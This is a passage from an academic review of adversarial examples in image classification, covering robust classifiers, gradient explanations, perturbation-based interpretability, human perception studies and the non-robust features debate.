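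Automatic scores of image quality are less reliable here. Santurkar and colleagues reported an Inception Score of 259.0 on ImageNet, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score rises when a separate network classifies the images confidently. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, was much worse than BigGAN's (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). They suggest that their images are essentially adversarial examples that transfer to the scoring network and raise its confidence.

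Readable changes can also show that a classifier relies on a shortcut. When the researchers trained classifiers only to tell horses from zebras, with a limit on each pixel value, the attack changed the background instead of the animal. The classifiers had apparently learned to use the background. Such an image helps us understand a classifier even though it looks less like the intended class.

### Shrinking the gradient

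Menn and colleagues explain the effect of adversarial training through the length of the gradient. If the gradient $g$ of the loss hardly changes within the limit, the worst-case loss is roughly

$$L(x)+\epsilon\,\|g\|_2 \quad\text{or}\quad L(x)+\epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

The left expression applies when the limit is on Euclidean length, and the right one when it is on each pixel value. $\|g\|_2$ is the gradient's Euclidean length (its L2 norm) and $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of its absolute values. Adversarial training therefore favours small gradients. Menn and colleagues argue that this removes noise, because noise lengthens the gradient without improving performance. They also argue that it spreads weight evenly over equally useful pixels, which restores parts of the object that an ordinary gradient leaves out.

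Their example is the linear score discussed earlier for two equally bright pixels, which depends only on the sum of the two weights. If both pixels have the value $v$, these three pairs of weights all give the same score:

| Weights | Score | Squared L2 norm | Score lost to a perturbation of length 0.1 | Score lost to a change of 0.1 at each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1 | $2v$ | 10 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
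| 2 and 0 | $2v$ | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 1 | $2v$ | 2 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The second pixel doesn't appear in the gradient when the weights are 2 and 0, but it does when they are 1 and 1. If the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited, adversarial training should favor the equal weights, because they lose 0.14 instead of 0.20.

With a limit on each pixel value, however, the two pairs lose the same amount, so this limit doesn't favour spreading weight evenly. It does penalise 3 and −1, so it should still reduce speckle from weights of opposite sign. Menn and colleagues mention only the L2 norm, but Tsipras and colleagues obtained readable pictures with both kinds of limit. Even spreading therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, and removing opposing weights may matter more.

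Tsipras and colleagues also analysed an artificial task in which adversarial training concentrates a classifier's weight instead of spreading it. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are only weakly related to it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on it. Shifting every weak feature by 0.06 away from the label usually reverses that sign and reduces accuracy to below 1%. A classifier trained against such shifts puts its weight on the one reliable feature and stays 95% accurate.

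This doesn't contradict the two-pixel example, because the features here are not equally useful. But it suggests that gradients may also be clean because the network stops using many weak patterns. Menn and colleagues expect a robust network's gradient to contain more of the object, whereas in the artificial task it contains fewer features. Both could happen in a real network. Averaging perturbations over several robust networks would help check the claim about completeness. If each network already has the whole outline, the average should look much like any single network's perturbation.

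The most direct evidence for the norm explanation comes from networks trained with a penalty on the gradient. Tsipras and colleagues cite 2018 work by Ross and Doshi-Velez, who found that the penalty made gradients more readable and that targeted adversarial examples resembled the target class. But they found this resemblance in digit and character recognition, where perturbations from ordinary networks can already contain recognisable shapes.

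Kaur and colleagues found readable gradients with randomised smoothing too. This method labels an image by a vote over many noisy copies, and such networks usually train on noisy images. It involves no search for the worst perturbation, but the norm explanation can still apply. For a linear score with a squared-error loss and noise $n$ of standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+n)-y)^2\big]=(w\cdot x-y)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$$

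Training on noisy copies therefore adds a penalty on the squared L2 norm of the weights. Deep networks are not linear, so this result applies to them only by analogy.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine what a classifier's gradients look like. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which draws on robust classifiers to guide image generation, cites a 2021 proof that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. An unreadable gradient is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned nothing recognisable.

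*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on a different explanation. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, often called the data manifold. If a classifier is more robust to changes that leave this manifold than to changes along it, its gradients must lie approximately along the manifold, so they point towards other natural-looking images.

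In the two-pixel example, this gives the same answer as the norm. The natural images have two equal pixels, so natural changes change both pixels by the same amount. The weights 2 and 0 are the sum of a useful part (1 and 1) and a part that responds only to differences between the pixels (1 and −1). Removing the second part leaves the score of every natural image unchanged and halves the squared norm from 4 to 2. The explanations may therefore describe the same process, at least when the limit is on Euclidean length.

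### Robust networks that still accept noise

Robust classifiers do not always produce readable images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and changed it until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They then measured how varied the resulting images were, using the participation ratio:

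$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the images along independent directions. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, $d$ is 10. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, $d$ was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, $d$ was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

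Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions, but even the most robust networks had dimensions far higher than those of real images. Only the few classes with the lowest dimensions gave results that matched human perception, so readability varies by class as well as by network.

The starting noise probably accounts for much of the high dimension. Random noise already varies in every direction, so if a network needs only a small change to become confident, the results vary almost as much as the noise did. The measure therefore partly reflects how small a change the search needed, which is closely related to robustness. The threshold is also hard for robust networks to reach, since they typically give a correctly classified CIFAR-10 image a probability of only 60% to 70%. Still, the experiment shows that the pictures from Santurkar and colleagues may be readable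 partly because of their more natural starting points.

### Searching at several resolutions

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make a classifier robust without adversarial training. They made copies of each image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, scaled them to the same size and stacked them as one input with 12 colour channels instead of three. They also gave each copy random noise and small changes in position, contrast and colour. The network learned to classify the whole stack.

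They combined this with predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers responding to a dog. An ordinary average would let one fooled predictor dominate. If three predictors give car logits of 2, 3 and 40, the mean is 15 but the median is 3. Their method, CrossMax, first adjusts the logits so that no predictor or class gains an advantage from unusually high values. It then takes the median, or another chosen rank, for each class.

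Targeted attacks on the resulting classifier changed CIFAR-100 images in readable ways, such as turning a pear into an apple and a cloud into a mountain. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under attacks of 8/255. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) later found that the defence was less robust than these figures suggested, and that its gradients had been unreliable guides for the attacks in the original tests.

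The dispute affects what can be inferred from readable perturbations. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that if adversarial attacks on a model typically look interpretable, the model will also be robust. The later evaluation is evidence against this, and it cites ME-Net, an earlier defence that also had interpretable perturbations but low robustness. A network can apparently respond to readable features and still be vulnerable to other changes.

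Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that the form of the attack can make a perturbation readable. They wrote the perturbation as a sum of patterns at different resolutions and optimised all of them together:

$$\delta=\sum_r \mathrm{enlarge}(P_r)$$

$P_r$ is the pattern at resolution $r$. On an image 32 pixels wide, one value in the coarsest pattern covers 64 pixels. If enlarging the pattern copies that value to each of those pixels, its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Suppose each pixel's gradient is a shared signal of 0.1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sum then has a signal of 6.4 and noise of 8, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves from 0.1 to 0.8. This works like averaging over networks, except that the noise cancels between neighbouring pixels.

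They used this method to turn ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP models into image generators. The sum includes a pattern at full resolution, so it can represent any perturbation, though it favours broad changes. The search can explain why the results are smooth, but the information that makes them look like one class instead of another must come from the classifier. This supports the view of Menn and colleagues that ordinary networks contain recognisable features that are hard to see in the usual perturbations.

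### Perturbations as explanations of a network

Researchers disagree about whether pixel perturbations can explain what an ordinary network has learned. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) think perturbations can do this if each one has to work on many images. They argue that a perturbation made for a single photograph depends heavily on that photograph, so it is a poor guide to the network's general behaviour and weak evidence that the network sees differently from people.

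They therefore computed one perturbation for a whole category. To make ResNet-50 label ostriches as German shepherds, the perturbation $p$ had to satisfy

$$P_{I\sim\text{ostrich}}\big(K(I+p)=\text{German shepherd}\big)\ge\gamma,\qquad \|p\|\le\eta$$

$K$ is the classifier, $\gamma$ is the required success rate and $\eta$ limits the size of the perturbation. A further condition limited the perturbation's effect on other classes, such as jellyfish. The version used to explain a network instead of fooling it dropped the restriction to one category, started from a seed image and strengthened the parts of the perturbation that activated deeper layers. The perturbations then showed recognisable features of the target class, even on networks without adversarial training.

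This is similar to averaging over networks, but it averages gradients over images on a single network. The result can describe that network, while the averages from Menn and colleagues describe what 270 networks share. The extra step makes the result harder to interpret because it selects the parts of the pattern that the network responds to most. That selection uses only the classifier, so it shouldn't add features from elsewhere, but the seed image might. Features that reappear with very different seeds would be more convincing.

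Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, hold that pixel-level perturbations teach us little beyond the fact that attacks are possible. They instead changed the internal values, or latents, of BigGAN and pasted the generated patch into photographs. The patch had to work on many photographs and in random positions:

$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\Big]$$

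$C$ is the classifier, and $A$ applies a random transformation $t$ to the patch and places it in photograph $x$ at location $l$. The last term discourages fine speckle and can also reward patches that look realistic but unlike the target class.

In one example, the aim was to make a ResNet-50 label bees as flies. A patch optimised pixel by pixel had no clear objects, but the BigGAN patch showed coloured circles. The BigGAN patch is readable largely because the generator learned to produce images resembling photographs. The extra term also penalises speckle, so the patch would probably have looked like something recognisable whatever the classifier had learned.

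Casper and colleagues therefore tested their interpretation without the generator. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light, which also has coloured circles, into a picture of a bee. The network's label changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence. This is much better evidence about the classifier than the patch itself, though it would be stronger if most other pasted objects had no such effect. Resemblance to the target is not enough, since patches made from shrunken photographs of the target class gave that class an average confidence of only 0.24%.

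The two groups disagree less than they seem to, since neither thinks that an ordinary perturbation for one photograph explains much about a network. Akhtar and colleagues let the pixels vary freely but require the pattern to work on many images, whereas Casper and colleagues also restrict the patterns that the attack can produce. Recognisable structure is stronger evidence about the classifier when the pixels are free. Using a generator makes the result easier to describe, but it then needs a separate test, such as the one with the traffic light.

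### Searching only shapes or faces

Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, removed texture and colour altogether. They described a closed outline as a sum of waves:

$$z(s)=\sum_{k=-K}^{K}c_k\,e^{iks}$$

As $s$ runs from 0 to $2\pi$, $z(s)$ traces the outline. Its real and imaginary parts give the horizontal and vertical position. The program fills in the outline by calculating how many times the curve winds around each pixel. The attack then adjusts the coefficients $c_k$ until a network assigns the shape, shown on a black background, to the target class. With $K=25$ there are only 51 coefficients.

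For tench, a kind of fish, the result was a recognisable fish silhouette, and the network's other top predictions included coho and hammerhead. For ice bear, the target's probability rose from 1.14% at $K=5$ to 98.86% at $K=25$. The researchers tested seven networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With more than 20 wave terms, most networks predicted the target label over 96% of the time.

The search space guarantees a connected outline but contains nothing specific to fish, so the silhouette is good evidence that the network associates tench with that shape. The high success rate is harder to interpret, because many of the 1,000 shapes may exploit details that influence the network but mean little to a person, as speckle can. For example, a golden retriever has no very distinctive outline, yet a rather abstract shape reached 81.52% for that class.

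The researchers also used the shapes as masks to find the smallest part of a photograph that a network needs to classify it correctly. For a picture of a candle, 1.68% of the image, around the flame and wick, was enough. But complicated masks sometimes grew thin tails outside the object, and the researchers warn that the mask's shape can influence the answer. They recommend simpler outlines for masking, with $K$ around 6.

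Attacks on face recognition restrict the search in a different way. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, describe an attack called BoundStyle that changes the latents of StyleGAN3, a generator of realistic images. It looks for a small change $\delta$ to a face's latent code $l$ that makes the recognition system find the face less similar to a stored photograph $x_e$ of the same person:

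$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\beta}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(F(G(l+\delta)),\,F(x_e)\big)$$

$G$ is the generator, $F$ turns a face into a list of features, and $\beta$ keeps the change small enough for people to recognise the person. The attack is untargeted. Semantic attacks like this can make a face look slightly older or alter its pose or expression. These changes are meaningful because the generator had already learned how faces vary. The classifier only determines which of the available changes are useful for the attack.

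An attack that visibly changes a face's age may still fool the system through imperceptible pixel changes. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate, a rival attack based on a diffusion model, adds such changes alongside its visible edits. Its success dropped markedly after JPEG compression and similar filters, which mainly remove fine pixel changes and leave a face looking just as old. Without this test, researchers could easily have attributed errors that depended on the hidden changes to the visible edits. Shapira and colleagues found no clear signs of hidden changes in BoundStyle.

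## Whether perturbations change what people see

In 2023, Menn and colleagues claimed that the features added by the generation effect mislead people as well as networks. They did not test their targeted examples on people, so the evidence that these features mislead people has to come from other studies.

### Three different tasks

Studies of people and adversarial perturbations use three quite different tasks.

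- **Recognising a perturbation shown alone.** The 80.7% recognition result from Menn and colleagues belongs here. It supports masking, because it shows that the perturbation contains the object's shape, but it doesn't show that adding the perturbation changes how the photograph looks to anyone.
- **Noticing that an image was altered.** In the bird survey by Redgrave and Czajka, most people noticed the change from 4/255 upwards. This supports neither effect, since people can notice random noise too.
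- **Seeing another class in the altered image.** Only this task tests whether generation misleads people.

The last task is difficult to set up because people usually see the original object so clearly that the perturbation can't affect their answer. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by showing images very briefly, asking people to compare two altered images, and using perturbations from robust classifiers.

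### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested targeted perturbations on 38 people. Participants chose between two classes (dog or cat, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage). Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns. The researchers reasoned that the short exposure leaves the brain little time for feedback between visual areas, so it works more like a network that only passes information forwards.

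They attacked ten networks jointly, each preceded by a layer that imitates the eye by blurring the image away from the centre of gaze. They set epsilon to 32/255 (about 0.125), which is six times the value Menn and colleagues used and large enough to notice on the screen.

A visible pattern could cause errors just by spoiling the image. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size but breaks its alignment with the photograph. The upside-down version changed the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the normal version succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. Most participants were also less accurate with the normal version than with the upside-down one: 22 of 35 for pets, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for vegetables.

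Menn and colleagues cite this study as showing a drop in accuracy of about 10%. Elsayed and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't state that figure in their results. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report the same experiment with more statistics. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down control (95% confidence interval). The 10% figure may come from a comparison with unaltered images, but that comparison includes errors that any visible pattern would cause.

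Even the 4 to 9 points are weak evidence for generation. A perturbation that lines up with a dog can lower the dog's contrast or break up its edges without adding anything cat-like. Someone who can't make out the dog will answer "cat" about half the time, so masking alone could produce these errors.

Another condition in the same study avoids this problem. For example, participants saw an aeroplane perturbed towards either dog or cat, with an epsilon of 40/255, and had to answer "dog" or "cat". Making the aeroplane harder to see doesn't favour either answer. In all three groups of classes, people chose the target significantly more than half the time. This is much better evidence that the perturbation contains some features of the target class, though a slight resemblance in texture would be enough to bias a forced choice. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when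 they answered slowly.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images fooled people only under time pressure. When Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog test on 50 people with no time limit, the error rate was still higher with the normal perturbation (13.5%) than with the control (8.9%). They accept that the perturbation may simply have obscured details people need to tell the animals apart.

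### Comparing two altered images

The other experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations (epsilon of 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255) and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a given class (the table uses "cat" as an example). In January 2024, Google DeepMind published *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, in which Elsayed and Mozer (2024) described these experiments for a general audience.

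| Experiment | The two images | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat perturbed to look more like a cat to networks, and the same cat perturbed to look less like one | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Another object perturbed towards cat, and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Another object perturbed towards cat, and the same object perturbed towards truck | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

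Veerabadran and colleagues warn that people in Experiment 2 may have chosen the sharper of the two cats. That is a confound for a general theory of perception, but masking predicts that the less cat-like image loses contrast, so people might well choose on that basis.

In Experiment 3, the normal perturbation distorted the photograph more visibly than the mirrored one did, but a further control suggested that people weren't choosing by distortion. Experiment 4 rules out distortion as the explanation more directly, because the same two images led to different choices depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks. It provides the best evidence of the three for generation.

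The effect is very small. At an epsilon of 2/255, the smallest of the four perturbation sizes, people in Experiment 4 made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the images did so on 85.3%. If each participant's 96 counted trials were spread evenly over the four sizes, the average person picked the predicted image about 12.5 times out of 24 at this size, where guessing would give 12. The 389 participants together made about 9,300 choices at this size. With that many choices, chance would typically move the overall share by only half a percentage point, so the study can detect an effect too small to see in any one person's answers.

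A simple model of guessing shows how little 52% requires. Suppose people detect something of the target on a share $q$ of trials and guess on the rest. The share of predicted choices is then

$$p = q + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

For $p = 0.52$, $q$ is only 4%. A faint influence on every trial would give the same average.

Choices above chance show that the perturbation pushes people's judgements in the same direction as the network's, but not that anyone saw a cat in a photograph of a vase. According to Elsayed and Mozer, participants still saw the original object clearly and typically felt that their choice was arbitrary. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single altered images, people made relatively few errors, even at a perturbation size of 16/255. These experiments support a weak version of generation, in which the added pattern has some connection with the target class for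 people too, but they count against the stronger claim that the pattern makes people misclassify the image, at least at these sizes.

It is also unclear which features people responded to. In a fifth experiment, 396 participants compared perturbations from convolutional networks with those from self-attention networks, which can directly relate distant parts of an image. Participants more often chose the self-attention version as closer to the target class. Those perturbations contained stronger edges, and the difference in edge strength was weakly correlated with people's choices (0.16). But the edges seemed to follow those already in the photograph rather than add a new feature, such as a crest on a hen.

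None of these experiments used ordinary perturbations from a single network. For Experiments 2 to 4, Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six networks jointly and applied random rotations, shifts and changes of scale at each step, so that the perturbation would work under different viewing conditions. Menn and colleagues stress that recognisable features appear in perturbations without such extra constraints, but we can't tell from these experiments whether those perturbations also influence people. One extra step, the layer that imitates the eye, may be unnecessary, since it did not reliably increase the bias by much.

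### When people report the target class

Perturbations computed on robust classifiers can have a far larger effect on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed online participants each image for 200 milliseconds, then asked them to choose from nine kinds of animal. They computed the perturbations on a single ResNet-50, trained either ordinarily or adversarially, and limited their Euclidean length to 30. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that length has a root mean square change of about 0.08 per value, roughly four times the 0.02 steps used by Menn and colleagues.

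People chose the target class about 60% of the time when images had targeted perturbations from the robust networks, compared with 11% for guessing. About 90% of answers no longer matched the original class when the perturbations were untargeted. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had no targeted effect. Blending the photograph with a real image of the target class, within the same size limit, didn't work either, so the size of the change can't explain the result. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the untargeted effect, which suggests that perturbations can mislead people even when they aren't rushed.

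This is the strongest evidence that a limited perturbation can make people report another class. But it applies to robust classifiers, and the null result for the ordinary network counts against the broader claim by Menn and colleagues. They could reply that noise hides the features in a single network's perturbation, and that an average over many networks might still mislead people. An example from Elsayed and colleagues weakly supports this. A cat perturbed towards dog looked less and less like a dog as they reduced the number of networks from ten to one. But they chose a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog, and they offer the example only as an intuition. A proper test would be to show people averaged targeted perturbations from the 270 ordinary networks, at the size Gaziv and colleagues used and with the same nine choices.

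Asking people to choose from a short list can also exaggerate what they see, since someone can choose "frog" just because an image is green. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise instead of photographs, participants chose the target 70% of the time, even though the images for some classes were often unconvincing.

Researchers have debated this problem using more obviously artificial images. Zhou and Firestone (*Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 2019) reported that people could often make sense of images that had fooled networks. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020) found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied a lot between participants and images. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and the few answers available. When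 they controlled for the choice of images, the answer options and other details of the design, agreement fell to near chance. The orange fur in the cat-to-tiger example would invite this kind of guess. Asking people to name what they see, without a list, would be a stricter test.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence on how closely robust classifiers match people is more mixed. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used the image generator BigGAN to make 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers disagreed. For instance, one might label an image a lion and the other a race car. Sixty participants chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

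The four classifiers predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On every trial exactly one of the two competing classifiers agreed with the participant, so the average over the four had to be close to 50% whatever people saw. The narrow range around that average means that none of the four matched people's choices much better than the others.

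A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers that the researchers had not used to make the images. These agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust classifiers therefore share some, but not all, of the features people use. The study provides little evidence about small perturbations, since its images were entirely synthetic and Reznik and colleagues searched for cases where classifiers disagree.

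People also disagree with one another. The preprint *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images near a network's boundary between two classes. The variation in people's answers correlated with their response times. Adjusting a model to the group's answers improved its predictions by about 4%, and adjusting it to an individual's answers added about 2%. The average bias of a few points in the DeepMind study could also hide differences in how easily people are influenced.

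*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses brain scans instead of people's choices. It studies models of the brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, using perturbations that were too small for people to notice in a pilot experiment. It reports brain-like directions in models built on robust networks but not in those built on standard ones. This agrees with the difference Gaziv and colleagues found, but it is evidence about models of the brain, not about what people see.

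### When a changed label is an error

Researchers who test robustness usually assume that a perturbation of up to 8/255 doesn't change an image's true class, so they count every wrong label as a classifier error. Fort (2025) questions this assumption in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

The note mainly concerns a dispute over the multi-resolution classifier that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed. Zhang and colleagues had reported that an attack reduced its accuracy to near zero, but their code restarted from the already altered image up to 20 times, so the total change could reach 160/255 instead of the 8/255 limit. They acknowledged the mistake. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, still well below the 48% in the original paper.

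Fort then looked at attacks that succeeded within the limit. One changed the classifier's label from house to road, and another changed it from sea to mountain. He showed both images to a lecture audience in November 2024, gave them a limited set of classes to choose from, and reports that they overwhelmingly agreed with the classifier's new labels.

This was an informal demonstration with two selected images. Fort gives no number of participants, and people in a lecture hall can influence one another. CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels across, so a few changed pixels can alter a large part of an object. The limited list of answers raises the same concern as before. A perturbation of 8/255 may sometimes be enough to change what people see in a tiny image, but we can't estimate how often.

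When a perturbation changes what people see, whether a classifier's answer is an error depends on how we define error. Elsayed and colleagues define it as an answer that differs from the label people gave the original image, assuming the perturbation is too small to change the true class. They treat the judgement of people with unlimited time as the test of that assumption. If unhurried viewers see a road in an altered image of a house, the assumption fails, and "road" is a reasonable answer for a classifier to give. Under this definition, a classifier that still answers "house" counts as robust even though it disagrees with people.

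Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and an attack changes 50 of those 80 labels. The classifier's accuracy under attack is 30%. If people with unlimited time would give the classifier's new label to 5 of the 50 altered images, only 45 of the changes are errors by human standards, and the accuracy should be 35%. This correction would probably be larger for classifiers whose perturbations look meaningful, so it could change how defences rank. Researchers would need fresh human labels for the altered images, from people who had not seen the originals or the classifier's answers.

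## Human-identifiable features and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer the best-known rival to Menn and colleagues' account. They argue that images contain patterns that predict the class well but are fragile and mean nothing to people. Ordinary training rewards a network only for correct labels, so the network uses these patterns as readily as a tail or a pair of ears, and an attack can exploit this by changing the fragile patterns. On this view, a perturbation works because the network responds to the speckle itself, not because the speckle hides the features that matter.

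### What makes a feature non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation in an allowed set $\Delta$:

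$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but a perturbation can reverse what it predicts. If the average of $y f(x)$ is 0.6 and an allowed perturbation can lower it by 1, the worst-case average is −0.4.

Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the size of the allowed perturbation. The definition also contains nothing about people. The paper describes non-robust features as brittle "and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but being brittle doesn't make a feature incomprehensible. Much of the disagreement with Menn and colleagues is about this inference.

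Ilyas and colleagues credit Gabriel Goh with pointing out another gap in the definition. If a useful robust feature, such as the presence of a fin, is added to a fragile pattern that predicts nothing, the sum counts as a useful non-robust feature. An attack could then work entirely by changing the fragile pattern. They answer that a network could not learn to classify clean images from such perturbations, and their main experiment tests whether a network can learn to do so from adversarial perturbations.

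### Training a network on mislabelled images

The experiment on CIFAR-10 has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by taking the next class in the list, so that every dog gets the target "frog".
3. Run a targeted attack on the ResNet-50, with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. That is a root mean square change of about 0.009 per pixel value, or 2.3 brightness steps out of 255.
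4. Relabel the altered image as the target class.
5. Train a new network on the altered images and new labels, then test it on clean images with their true labels.

Nearly all the training labels look wrong to a person. The table shows the new networks' results, including those from a control in which a robust network replaced the ordinary ResNet-50 in step 3. The ImageNet version uses nine broad classes and a maximum perturbation length of 3.

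| Training images and labels | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Random targets, perturbations from a robust network | 25.2% | not reported |
| Next class, perturbations from a robust network | 5.8% | not reported |

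The 63.3% that Menn and colleagues cite in 2022 is thus the CIFAR-10 result for random targets. The result for fixed targets is lower but more striking. With random targets, the visible object has almost no connection with the label, so using it would barely help the new network. With fixed targets, a visible dog always predicts the label "frog" in the training images, and a network that learned this rule would get every clean dog wrong. Yet the new network gave the true label for 43.7% of clean images and the shifted label for only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the faint perturbation than on the visible object.

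In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered an unrelated starting image, with no limit on the size of the change, until a network's last layer before the logits responded as it did to a labelled training image. When they used an ordinary network, the altered image still looked more like the starting image. A new network trained on such images nevertheless reached 87.7% accuracy on clean test images, but only 0.8% under an attack of length 0.25. When they used a robust network instead, a new network trained on the resulting images reached 85.4% on clean images and 48.2% under the same attack, without adversarial training of its own. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on which patterns the training images contain.

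### Why learning from perturbations can work

A linear classifier shows how a network could learn true labels from falsely labelled images. The calculation below uses the kind of data that Ilyas and colleagues analyse in their theory, but it is not from their paper. Let the images of class $y$ follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The best linear classifier then has weights $w=\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and the most damaging perturbation of length $\epsilon$ points along $w$.

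Now perturb every image towards the opposite class and swap its label. Images with the new label +1 have the mean $-\mu+\epsilon w/\|w\|$, so a classifier trained on them has weights $\Sigma^{-1}(-\mu+\epsilon w/\|w\|)$. Its average score on clean images of class +1 is

$$-\,w\cdot\mu+\epsilon\|w\|$$

This is positive when $\epsilon$ exceeds $w\cdot\mu/\|w\|$, the distance from the average image to the original classifier's boundary. The new classifier therefore tends to get clean images right exactly when the attack was strong enough to change the average image's label.

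Suppose an image has a prominent feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a faint one with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The original classifier is 98.7% accurate, and its boundary lies 0.125 from the average image. If the perturbation size $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a classifier trained on the perturbed images with swapped labels gets 91% of clean images right, because the perturbation has reversed the faint feature. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, it gets about 16% right, because the prominent feature now has the wrong label and the faint one barely predicts the label.

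The second case resembles the control with the robust network. That network resists perturbations of length 0.5, so the attack rarely changed its prediction. The new network therefore learned the visible objects under the wrong names, and it gave the shifted label for 65.5% of clean images.

Theory on this point is limited. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even when an arbitrarily strong adversary has perturbed the training data so far that almost all of it is mislabelled. According to the paper, however, this does not carry over to CIFAR-10. *Feature Purification* (2020) presents theoretical results on adversarial examples for certain ReLU networks, which it describes as the first to address what such networks learn in their hidden layers. The linear calculation shows only that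 the mechanism is possible. It does not depend on what the faint feature looks like, so learning from perturbations is not in itself evidence that people can't recognise them.

### The reply that the labels were partly right

Menn and colleagues argue that the perturbations contained recognisable features of the target class. If a perturbation adds frog features to a picture of a dog, the label "frog" is partly correct, and the new network can learn from the picture what frogs look like. They said in 2022 that this explains the result, but in 2023 they called it a partial explanation.

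The reply depends on the generation effect, because masking teaches a network very little about the target. Suppose each perturbation with random targets adds an amount $g$ of the target's features and removes an amount $m$ of the original object's. Nine in ten images labelled "frog" were originally something else, and these gain $g$. Of the images with other labels, about one in ten was originally a frog, and these lose $m$. On average, images labelled "frog" therefore contain more frog features than the others by

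$$0.9\,g+0.1\,m$$

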